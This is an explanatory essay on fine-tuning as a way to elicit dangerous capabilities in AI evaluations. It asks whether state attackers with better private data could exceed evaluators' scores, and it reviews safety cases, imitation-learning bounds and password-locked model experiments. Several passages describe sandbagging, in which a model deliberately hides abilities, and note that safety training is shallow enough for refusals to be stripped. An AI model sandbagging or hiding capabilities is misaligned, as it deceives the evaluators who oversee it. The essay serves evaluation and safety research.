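# Supervised fine-tuning as a test of dangerous capabilities when threat actors hold better private data

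## How fine-tuning is used to measure what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can perform a task, whether or not it normally would. AI developers and government institutes run these evaluations, mostly on large language models, to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or build weapons. Asking the model is not enough, because developers train models to refuse such requests, and a model may also answer badly for reasons that a determined user could remove. Evaluators therefore sometimes train the model further before testing it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked examples of the task, known as demonstrations. If it still performs poorly, an attacker would probably get little help from it either. This is not certain, because a state or another well-resourced attacker may have better demonstrations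 than the evaluator does.

### Why the score depends on the evaluator's effort

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to answer as a professional translator would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. On this definition, one good prompt is enough to prove that a model has an ability, but no number of bad prompts can prove that it lacks one, because someone may yet find a better prompt. Even small details in a prompt can affect the answers. The paper mentions earlier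 work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompting, tools or further training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason in steps. Testing the model without those aids would have badly underestimated what it could do.

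Shah and colleagues want the evaluator to find the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of work. They concede that there is no natural stopping point, since further improvement is always possible, but they think that outdoing every conceivable attacker would be a poor use of resources. Stopping too early leads to under-elicitation, a result below what the relevant attacker could get from the model.

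### One evaluation from start to finish

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could use test results to argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. A structured argument like this, backed by evidence, is called a safety case. The paper's worked example shows where elicitation fits into the argument.

The assessment begins with a threat actor, meaning a person, group or state that might use the model to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues choose a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They ask whether the model would make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up. They look at the easiest routes to harm first, reasoning that a model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious worry for other attacks.

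Nobody can run that test on a real power grid, so the evaluator needs a proxy task, a safe and measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one. Here the proxy is two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them. A capture-the-flag challenge is a security exercise that a player solves by finding a hidden string in a test system, so a computer can mark it. For other dangers, Shah and colleagues list proxies such as multiple-choice questions, free answers that a person marks, and trials in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help.

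The evaluator next elicits the model's capabilities by rewriting the prompts, connecting the model to tools such as a web browser, adding software that lets it work through a task in many steps, and fine-tuning it on suitable data. The evaluator tests each change on a separate development set of tasks, and continues until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement. Goemans and colleagues vary the standard with the threat actor. Limited elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated actor, while a sophisticated one calls for the best known methods. So an evaluator who has ruled out danger from a non-expert after limited elicitation has not yet tested what a state could do by fine-tuning the same model.

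Finally, the evaluator compares the model's score with people's scores. Ideally, non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges using only internet search, and the evaluator uses their results to determine which score corresponds to an apprentice's ability. If the model scores below that level on both sets, the developer can claim that it lacks the capability. Otherwise, the developer needs safeguards or a different argument. That level represents a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protection. Developers often plan to act while a model is still some way below it.

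Volunteers in a capability study may be less motivated than real attackers, and a developer eager to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. An unreliable human baseline can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, but poor elicitation nearly always makes it look safer. Goemans and colleagues therefore count supervised fine-tuning as evidence that the evaluator tried hard enough to elicit the model's abilities, though they say this evidence is weaker if a state has better data than the evaluator.

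### What supervised fine-tuning does

The evaluator collects pairs of a prompt *x* and a good answer *y*. For a coding task, *x* might be a programming problem and *y* a program that solves it. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts.

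During training, the computer feeds the model a prompt together with its demonstrated answer and records how probable the model made each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Its negative logarithm is the loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

L(θ) = −log p(y | x; θ) = −[log p(y₁ | x; θ) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ)]

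Here θ stands for the parameters and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of 0.09 and a loss of about 2.4. If training raises the second token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of the answer becomes 0.36 and the loss falls to about 1.0.

In fine-tuning, an algorithm works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. It does this for all the demonstrations, often going through the set several times. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a large number of passes worked best in their experiments. The evaluator then tests the model on problems outside the demonstrations, so that a good score cannot come from memory alone.

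The formula does not take into account whether *y* is correct. Training adjusts the parameters to fit a flawed demonstration just as it does a sound one, and gives no credit for a correct answer that differs from the demonstration. Goemans and colleagues describe a case in which this could mislead an evaluator because the model cannot learn to follow the demonstrated method but could solve the task in another way that the evaluators did not think of.

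### What the other methods need

Prompting and tools do not change the model's parameters. Prompting requires only ingenuity and access to the model, and tools require some software around it. Both can raise a score considerably, and evaluators normally use them alongside fine-tuning, since training on demonstrations alone does not show what the model could do with a browser or a code interpreter.

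Reinforcement learning also changes the model's parameters, but the evaluator needs only a way to judge answers, not demonstrations. The model attempts a task repeatedly, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a given *y*, whereas reinforcement learning raises the average reward r(x, y) over answers the model produces. Greenblatt and colleagues used the simplest kind of reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In one of their methods, expert iteration, the model answers 640 problems once each, and the researchers then apply supervised fine-tuning to the model using its 64 best answers before starting the next round.

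Capture-the-flag challenges suit this method well because the hidden string shows whether an attempt succeeded. The method is harder to apply when judging an answer requires an expert or a real experiment.

Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to reward. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will, more often than not, solve none in a round of 640 attempts. When it does solve one, 63 of the 64 answers that go into training are still wrong. Good demonstrations are valuable to both evaluators and attackers because they show the model answers it would almost never have found by itself.

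### Refusals, existing abilities and new ones

A model may score higher after fine-tuning because it has stopped refusing, because it now uses an ability it already had, or because it has learned something new.

Refusals are the easiest obstacle to remove. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that safety fine-tuning adds only a shallow layer on top of a model's existing abilities and mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. If a model does not begin with a refusal, it will often answer. An evaluator who wants an upper estimate of the risk should therefore test a version of the model without safety training, or with its effects undone, because otherwise the score reflects the model's tendency to refuse as much as its ability.

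The line between the other two cases is less clear, but the size of the training set helps to distinguish them. If a handful of demonstrations improves a model's answers to a wide range of new problems, the model almost certainly had the ability already, because so few examples could hardly contain it. Fine-tuning on an entire French–English dictionary, by contrast, would teach the model vocabulary that it might never have had. Greenblatt and colleagues study only abilities that a model already has, and exclude very large training runs that create new ones. They also admit that, with an ordinary model, it is not always clear whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or restores one that earlier training had removed.

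Fine-tuning can bring out an ability the model already has or teach it a new one. An attacker has no reason to care which of these happens, but the difference matters a great deal to an evaluator. A few decent examples may be enough to bring out an existing ability, while teaching a new one may require knowledge that the evaluator's examples do not contain.

### Who is able to fine-tune a model

All this assumes that the threat actor can train the model. They may not be able to if the model is closed, meaning that outsiders can use it only through the developer's interface. A thief who copies the weights (the model's parameters) can train it freely, which is one reason Shah and colleagues put so much emphasis on security. Some developers also offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads demonstrations, and the developer trains a private copy that the customer can use but not download.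 An attacker could use such a service, but with less freedom than a thief who has the weights, because the developer can inspect the data and close the account.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and fine-tune them on a private computer, where the developer cannot see the data or withdraw the model. How much a threat actor can do this way depends on how capable the best open-weight models are.

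Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by four months on average since January. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score must be higher than that of the model it is catching up with. Even six months may be an underestimate, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their strongest models.

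*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures cyber skills more directly. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short security tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. In AISI's tests of models from 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

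It is unclear whether the gap is still closing. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that the lag has grown.

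A developer that fine-tunes a closed model today may therefore learn something about what anyone will be able to do with a downloadable model in roughly half a year. It could be sooner, because the measured lag between closed and open-weight models depends on elicitation. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full capabilities and thinks its results slightly understate them, whereas an attacker can download a model and fine-tune it.

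## Why an evaluator with weaker data can underestimate a model

If a state has better training data than the evaluator, the evaluator's fine-tuning is less convincing evidence of what a model cannot do. Goemans and colleagues briefly raise this objection to their own safety case. How much it matters depends on who the attacker is and how close the model came to the threshold.

### The objection inside the safety case

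Goemans and colleagues break the main claim of their safety case into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. They also record defeaters, reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence for it looks good. One of the narrow claims is that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model. This would be false if the model were sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability), but Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant when a safety case deals only with misuse. The claim would also be false under what they call prosaic under-elicitation, where the evaluators' work falls "short of the reasonably foreseeable elicitation capabilities of the threat actor".

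To show that its elicitation was adequate, a developer can give its records and transcripts to independent reviewers, follow guidelines from outside organisations, watch public leaderboards for new techniques it has missed, and fine-tune the model on the task. Fine-tuning addresses the suspicion that the model failed only because the evaluators asked in the wrong way. A model that still scores badly after training on worked solutions has failed despite all the help those solutions contain.

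Goemans and colleagues suggest that sophisticated attackers, particularly nation states, could have high-quality datasets that evaluators cannot obtain. Their example is a private, tailor-made database of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to enter or disrupt a computer system. Such a database could include flaws that nobody has reported to the software's makers. A model trained on it might perform better than the evaluators' fine-tuning suggested.

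They present this as a possibility and do not claim that any state has fine-tuned a model this way. Evidence that suitable private collections exist has to come from other sources. Their remedy is to set the capability threshold low enough to leave room for error, which does not require the evaluator to know how good the attacker's data is.

Secrecy can also be a problem earlier in the safety case, when evaluators choose which attacks to test for. They may not know about methods that governments keep secret for national security. Goemans and colleagues suggest addressing this by working with national cybersecurity authorities. Those authorities might also help with training data, but only with what their own country has collected and is willing to share with a company. An evaluator without such help may lack the right training examples and test tasks.

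The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is open to dispute because an evaluator can foresee that an intelligence agency has private data but not what the data contains. On a strict reading of the definition, the evaluator must match data it cannot copy, so ordinary effort will not be enough. On a loose reading, the evaluator may ignore data it knows nothing about, and a test could count as adequate even though a known attacker would get a better result. The strict reading fits the safety case better, because Goemans and colleagues list private data as a reason to doubt that elicitation was adequate.

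### Which attackers the objection concerns

Goemans and colleagues rank threat actors in seven tiers. The lowest four, in ascending order, are a novice with no technical skill, a technical non-expert (the actor in their worked example), an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience, and a practitioner with three to ten. Each has at most $1,000 to spend and uses commercial AI models. The top three are a cybersecurity expert, a moderately resourced state and a well-resourced state. The moderately resourced tier, which also includes commercial intrusion companies, spends $1 million to $10 million on an operation and has proprietary information and specialised tools. A well-resourced state spends $10 million to $1 billion on an operation that may last years, and it develops its own advanced systems, for example by fine-tuning on "highly curated private or sensitive datasets".

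The objection therefore hardly applies to the example that Goemans and colleagues work through. A technical non-expert with $1,000 is unlikely to have a secret database, and an evaluator with a team of security specialists almost certainly has better demonstrations. The objection applies when a developer makes the same kind of argument about a state. It could also apply if a well-equipped group passed its work on to others. For example, a company that sells intrusion tools might fine-tune a model on its own records and rent it to customers who have none. The customers' budgets would then be a poor guide to the quality of the data used to fine-tune the model.

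Goemans and colleagues define uplift as an improvement that makes a threat actor as effective as one in a higher tier. No tier lies above a well-resourced state, so by this definition no model could uplift one, however good the data. To rule out danger from such a state in a safety case, a developer would have to measure something else, such as how many attacks the state could run at once or how much each would cost. Goemans and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they call for an account of uplift that also covers larger and more frequent attacks.

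### The inference written out

Let S(M, D) be the score that model M reaches on a test after training on dataset D, with the same prompts, tools and training method each time. The evaluator trains the model on dataset D_E and observes S(M, D_E). The attacker has dataset D_A, and the risk depends on S(M, D_A), which the evaluator never sees. The difference between the two scores is:

g = S(M, D_A) − S(M, D_E)

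This is the part of under-elicitation that comes from data alone. Goemans and colleagues point out that an attacker may also have better tools or training methods, since some groups have reasons to hide their improvements. Those would raise the attacker's score further, but holding them fixed isolates the effect of the data.

If the capability threshold is a score of τ, the developer wants to conclude that S(M, D_A) is below τ. The evaluation has shown only that S(M, D_E) is below it. The conclusion follows if:

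S(M, D_E) + g < τ

Suppose the threshold is 50% of the tasks and the model solves 35% after the evaluator's fine-tuning. If the attacker's better data adds a gain g of 10 percentage points, the attacker reaches 45%. The evaluator underestimated the model but correctly concluded that it was below the threshold. If the model had solved 45% in the evaluation, the same gain would take the attacker to 55%, past the threshold. A data gap is therefore a stronger objection to a score just under the threshold than to one far below it.

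The attacker must also be able to train the model. A state would probably not upload a secret database to a foreign company's fine-tuning service, so it would need an open-weight model or stolen weights. The objection therefore matters most for developers who plan to release a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss after fine-tuning it to look for worst-case capabilities.

Even excellent data may add nothing if the model already has the ability and the evaluator's examples were enough to bring it out, so g would be close to zero. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models to test how many examples it takes to bring them out. A private list of unreported flaws could still add something, because it contains facts that elicitation can't extract from a model that never encountered them.

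Finally, the attacker's better data leads to a better model than the evaluator's only if the model can learn from it. A small model may fail to learn a sophisticated method, and a large one may learn to repeat the examples without being able to apply them to a new system.

### What makes one dataset better than another

Goemans and colleagues don't say what makes a dataset "high-quality". Correctness is the most obvious part, since a model learns from wrong demonstrations as readily as from right ones. In a capture-the-flag challenge, an evaluator can run every solution and discard the ones that don't find the hidden string. Where only a real operation or an experiment can show whether a method works, an evaluator may have to rely on an expert's opinion. A state that has carried out the operation knows whether the method worked and can leave failures out of its training data.

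A correct demonstration may still come from the wrong kind of task. Capture-the-flag challenges are designed to be solvable, and players know this. An intruder on a real network can't be sure that a solution exists, and defenders may notice the intrusion and respond. Records of real intrusions would show how skilled people deal with these conditions, and fine-tuning on them might improve a model's performance on a real network without raising its score on the proxy tasks. The formula for g would not capture that improvement, because S is a score on the proxy. Even an evaluator who obtained the attacker's dataset could fine-tune on it, see little change in the score, and wrongly conclude that the data was harmless.

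The amount of data matters too, and it can partly make up for a poor match with the real task. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) studied learners with many labelled examples from one setting and only a few from the setting that mattered. They found that the weighting of the two sets with the best performance guarantee in the setting that mattered depended on the sets' sizes and how different they were. In an experiment on judging the sentiment of texts, a well-chosen weighting did better than using either set alone or counting every example equally. An evaluator with thousands of public exercises and a few dozen realistic examples from experts is in a similar position, and need not rely on the public exercises alone.

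The last aspect of quality is whether the model can imitate the demonstrations. An expert's record of a task may list each command but omit the reason for it. If the expert chose a target because of something a colleague said, the model has to predict that choice without the fact that explains it, so it will learn to guess. Less expert solutions that include every step of reasoning might teach the same model more.

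Evaluators can improve their data in most of these respects. They can remove wrong answers where they are easy to check, and pay experts to write more examples and explain each step. Data that closely resembles the real task is probably the hardest to get, since the people who carried out secret operations hold the records.

### Errors that build up over a long task

Researchers in imitation learning, which studies how machines learn from demonstrations, have asked how far a trained model can fall short of the expert it copies. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, trained programs to play a car-racing game and Mario Bros. from recorded play. The usual theory of supervised learning assumes that a model meets the same kinds of situation in use as in training. This assumption fails once a program that copies a driver makes a bad turn, because the car is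 then at a point on the road that the expert never reached. The program has no example to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the resulting theorem. A task has T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for a mistake. In the situations that the expert meets, the model chooses a different action from the expert's with an average probability of ε. If J(expert) and J(model) are the expected total costs of the expert and the model, then:

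J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake. Over T steps, the probability that the model departs from the expert at least once is at most Tε. The other factor comes from the consequences, since a model that has departed from the expert may make a mistake at every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. For 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the expected number of extra mistakes can be as high as 50 × 50 × 0.01 = 25, or half the task, even though the model errs only once in a hundred steps while it stays where the expert would be. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number would be 0.5.

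Both terms on the right depend on the demonstrations. J(expert) is lower if the person who produced them was better at the task, and ε is lower if the model was trained on more of them or they were easier to copy. An attacker's demonstrations could be better in either respect. An evaluator who trains the model on mediocre solutions gets a guarantee only relative to those solutions.

Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the expected number of mistakes does grow with the square of the number of predictions. In one example they cite, each prediction becomes the input to the next. With 50 predictions, their formula gives about 9.4 expected mistakes at an error rate of 1%, and about 5.4 if better training halves that rate. The improvement therefore prevents about 4 mistakes, compared with 0.25 if mistakes did not affect later predictions.

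A simpler calculation shows how this could produce a large g. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model must get every one right, and the chance of an error is the same each time. A model that is 98% reliable at each step completes the task about 36% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable completes it about 61% of the time. If training on the evaluator's data produced the first model and training on the attacker's data produced the second, g would be about 24 percentage points, though a test of single steps would show a difference of only one point. These figures are invented, and real models can often detect an error and try again, which would narrow the gap.

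Fine-tuning may be less vulnerable to long tasks than the 2010 theorem implies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed training with the same loss that supervised fine-tuning uses. They assumed that the model is able to represent the expert's behaviour, that the same model acts at every step, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Under those conditions, and up to a constant factor, the reward the model loses in comparison with the expert is at most:

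R × log|Π| / n

Here R is the largest total reward the task offers, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of behaviours the model could have learned. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R equals T, and the limit grows in proportion to the length of the task, not its square. A capture-the-flag challenge that gives a reward of 1 for finding the string has an R of 1, so the limit does not grow with length.

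Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can return when an expert does not always act the same way in the same situation and every step earns a reward, unless the task allows recovery from a bad action. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copy worse relative to the expert. Simplified tests of text generation gave broadly the same result, with more exceptions. So an evaluator cannot assume that a small weakness in the data will grow into a large one just because the attack has many steps.

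The formula also supports the common-sense view that more demonstrations help, since ten times as many reduce its limit on the loss to a tenth. But the limit itself can be too high to be informative. If |Π| counted every setting of a model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, log|Π| would be about 11 billion. With 10,000 demonstrations, the formula would then limit the loss to about a million times the largest possible reward. Subtler measures of complexity give smaller numbers, and fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, but the bound still can't be used to estimate an attacker's likely score.

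Attackers who employ experts may also have those experts' corrections of a model's own actions, which no archive contains. Ross and colleagues proposed letting a model act, asking an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and adding the answers to the training set. Repeating this teaches the model to recover from its own mistakes. A state could have its operators correct a model this way, and an evaluator could hire specialists to do the same. Foster and colleagues found that, without further assumptions, such corrections do not improve on the best theoretical guarantee for ordinary demonstrations, though they accept that corrections may help in practice.

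### When the practice data differs from the real task

The theorem on imitation assumes that the demonstrations come from the task the model will later perform. Evaluators often have to train on a substitute. Ben-David and colleagues studied this problem for classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. A spam filter, for instance, may learn from one group's email, which they call the source domain, and then have to work on another person's email, the target domain. Apart from a term that shrinks as the learner sees more unlabelled examples, their bound is:

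ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error rate of classifier h in the target domain, and ε_S(h) is its error rate in the source domain. The distance d(S, T) measures how differently the two domains look to classifiers of the kind in use. One can estimate it by training a classifier to tell unlabelled examples from the two domains apart. The more accurate that classifier is, the greater the distance. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on the two domains. If λ is large, no classifier does well in both, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good one for the target.

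If a classifier is wrong 4% of the time in its source domain, half the distance between the domains is 0.20, and λ is 0.06, the bound allows an error rate of up to 30% in the target domain. For an evaluator, the source would be public exercises and the target would be real operations. An attacker who trains on records of real operations has the same source and target, so the distance is zero.

To calculate the distance, however, the evaluator would need examples of real operations, and to calculate λ it would need the answers as well. An evaluator with all this would have no data gap. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ is usually intractable to compute and makes the bound "very conservative and loose in many cases". A language model that plans an intrusion also does much more than sort inputs into two classes. The theorem therefore supports the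 general idea that mismatched data can hurt, but it cannot supply a figure for a real evaluation.

Neither theorem gives the size of g. Each sets an upper limit on how badly a trained model can do, and the difference between two upper limits does not bound the difference between the actual results. Suppose the imitation bound allows the evaluator's model 40 extra mistakes and the attacker's model 20. The models might make three each, in which case the attacker gains nothing from the better data. The theorems describe ways a gap could arise, but experiments are needed to find out how large it tends to be.

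### Where the argument loses force

The evaluator may have better data than the threat actor. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats this kind of evaluation as a substitution, in which a red team plays the part of the real attackers. The result is a safe upper limit only if the red team is at least as capable as the attackers it replaces. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. This means g is likely to be negative for lone terrorists, and the evaluation overstates what they could achieve.

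Redwood Research describes the comparison as one of labour and skills. The contractors are less capable than the whole open-source community, but they and the terrorists can both read whatever that community publishes, so a new training method helps both sides. This reasoning doesn't apply to a state's private data, which the contractors cannot read. More money would not fully solve this problem. If each contractor cost $100,000 a year, the team would cost $10 million, which is the lower end of what Goemans and colleagues expect a well-resourced state to spend on an operation. An evaluator could match that labour for a while but would still have no records of secret operations.

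The attackers with the best data may also need the model least. A state that owns a database of unreported flaws can give it to its own specialists. The data then improves what the state can do without the model as well as the model's score, so a large g need not mean a large increase in harm. The model may still help such a state, because specialists are few and a trained model can run in many copies. The state might use it to attack a thousand targets where it previously had the staff for ten. For such an actor, a developer would want to know how much work the model can take over, and a score for difficulty alone does not measure that.

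Private records of human work may also be less useful to a model than they appear. If the model cannot follow the demonstrated method, as in the case Goemans and colleagues describe, it could learn little from even an excellent state archive. An evaluator who used reinforcement learning and could grade the results reliably might find the model's own method and get a higher score than the state does with its archive.

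Because the evaluator never observes g, a critic could raise this objection against any low score. If the objection always succeeded, no evaluation could support a claim of safety. It matters in practice only when there is some reason to think that g is large enough to close the gap between the score and the threshold. Researchers can look for such a reason by giving good data to one copy of a model, withholding it from another, and comparing the results.

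Shah and colleagues leave open how much effort an evaluator should put into elicitation, though they think exceeding the threat actor's effort is probably too conservative. Their standard of comparable effort may be reasonable for most attackers, but an evaluator could put in many times the effort of a state with private records and still be training on worse examples.

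## Experiments with capabilities hidden on purpose

An evaluator never sees the score that better data would have produced. Researchers can work around this by measuring a model's ability, training the model to hide it, and testing how much of it each kind of training data recovers. They can then measure how far each result falls below the original score.

### How to hide an ability and measure its recovery

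In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues hid capabilities in password-locked models, which answer well when the prompt contains a particular phrase and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Because the researchers know the phrase, they can measure the model's full ability. They then fine-tune the model without the phrase, as an evaluator who didn't know it would have to, and see how close its score comes to the score with the phrase.

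Locking is itself a form of supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt *x*, the model learns to give the weak model's answer when it sees *x* alone, and the strong model's answer when the password appears before and after *x*. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, Greenblatt and colleagues inserted a wrong password, such as a chess opening or a remark about catching a swordfish, so the model could not treat any odd sentence as the password.

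Let L be the locked model's score without the password, C its score with the password, and S its score after an attempt to recover the ability. The share recovered is:

(S − L) / (C − L)

In one experiment on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the locked model solved about 3% without the password and about 45% with it. Fine-tuning that raised the score to 24% would have recovered half of the hidden ability.

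The four main tasks were MATH, code generation, code critiques and MMLU. For code generation, the locked model wrote programs to solve problems that GPT-4, a much more capable OpenAI model, could solve. For code critiques, GPT-4 put a mistake into a working program and explained the mistake, and the locked model had to explain what was wrong. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to biology.

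| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden ability | Weaker model it imitates | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| MATH | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's explanations |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

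The numbers in the models' names are their approximate sizes in billions of parameters, so all the models are small by 2026 standards. Greenblatt and colleagues used 10% of each set to train the weak model, 40% for locking, 30% for elicitation and 20% for testing. They took most of the demonstrations from GPT-4 instead of the strong model itself because a real evaluator does not know which style of answer would be easiest for a model to follow.

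### How few demonstrations can be enough

On the three tasks that require long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole program or proof gives the model more information than the letter of a correct option, and is harder to memorise.

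The model trained on the single demonstration 256, 512 or 1,024 times, and the researchers kept whichever number gave the best average test score over three runs. An evaluator needs test problems it can mark to make that choice, so it still needs a good test even if it has hardly any training data.

Prompting was much less effective on these models. Worked examples in the prompt did not raise the scores, and guesses at the password helped only when they were very close to it. Fine-tuning also worked when there was no explicit password. In one variation, the researchers trained a model to solve MATH problems well in English but badly in Spanish, where the formulas used a different notation. Fine-tuning on a few good Spanish solutions brought out the ability in Spanish, although the model had seen no such solutions during locking.

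An attacker with a large private archive would have had little advantage here over an evaluator with four good examples, so g, the gain from the attacker's better data, would have been close to zero.

Researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic later tested a model ten times larger. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team hid abilities in some models and another tried to work out which models were underperforming. Two of the models were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One, named Cedar, imitated an eight-billion-parameter model on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges. Its password was an indent of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the prompt's list of tools.

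For each test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on one successful attempt by a Claude Opus 4 model. On every test they tried, this raised Cedar's score above the one it reached with its password. Oak's score on 78 capture-the-flag challenges rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 from the password. By the formula above, the demonstration recovered about 270% of what the password revealed.

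So a model's performance with the password is not always the best it can do. The demonstration may have brought out some ability that the password left hidden, or taught Oak something about using the tools. Taylor and colleagues also saw gains in models with nothing hidden. One such model improved by 10 points on difficult science questions after training on a single solution. Most models became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses, but only because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. An evaluator therefore cannot use the size of a large improvement after fine-tuning to tell how much of a model's ability was hidden.

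This result comes from only two locked models, both made from the same original. The team looking for hidden abilities also ran out of time before it could train Oak on a capture-the-flag demonstration. The researchers obtained Oak's result after the game, when they knew what they were looking for.

Other experiments have found fine-tuning on a few examples less reliable. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested models of 20 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. In one set of experiments, they gave the models prompts that encouraged wrong answers, then fine-tuned the models on a small number of correct answers. Over five attempts, full fine-tuning raised the average MMLU score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B from about 27% to 64%, but with a reported spread of 19 points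 either side. On a set of science questions, the average was 77% and the spread was 32 points. An evaluator who trained the model only once could have got a result far below the average, whereas an attacker can repeat the training and keep the best version.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025), which compared elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities. Some of these models were password-locked in the usual way. Others were circuit-broken, meaning they had been trained so that their internal processing of the task was disrupted without the password. On two password-locked Mistral models, full fine-tuning on a few demonstrations reached average scores of only 28% and 18%, while putting five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, reached 58% and 51%. On one of the circuit-broken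 models, fine-tuning did better, reaching 58% compared with 27% for the worked examples.

These low scores are consistent with the 2024 results, in which MMLU also needed hundreds of demonstrations. They show that an evaluator with correct data can still miss an ability by using too little of the data or training on it badly. Niyigaba and colleagues obtained 52% on both locked Mistral models with the same number of demonstrations by adjusting only a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. They chose these heads by comparing the model's activity when it answered honestly with its activity when it underperformed. The improvement came from the training method alone, so a gap between an evaluator's score and an attacker's does not prove that the attacker has better data.

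### Demonstrations from a weaker model

Greenblatt and colleagues also replaced the good demonstrations with answers from Llama 7B, an early open-weight model from Meta. Llama 7B performed better than the model that the locked model imitated, but worse than the locked model could at its full hidden ability. Fine-tuning on Llama 7B's answers raised the locked model's score above Llama 7B's, but left it below that full ability, often by a wide margin. More demonstrations did not close the gap.

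The locked model probably did better than its teacher because it could not copy all of the teacher's mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. For a stronger model trained on a weaker one's answers, solving a problem correctly may be easier than predicting the weaker model's particular mistake.

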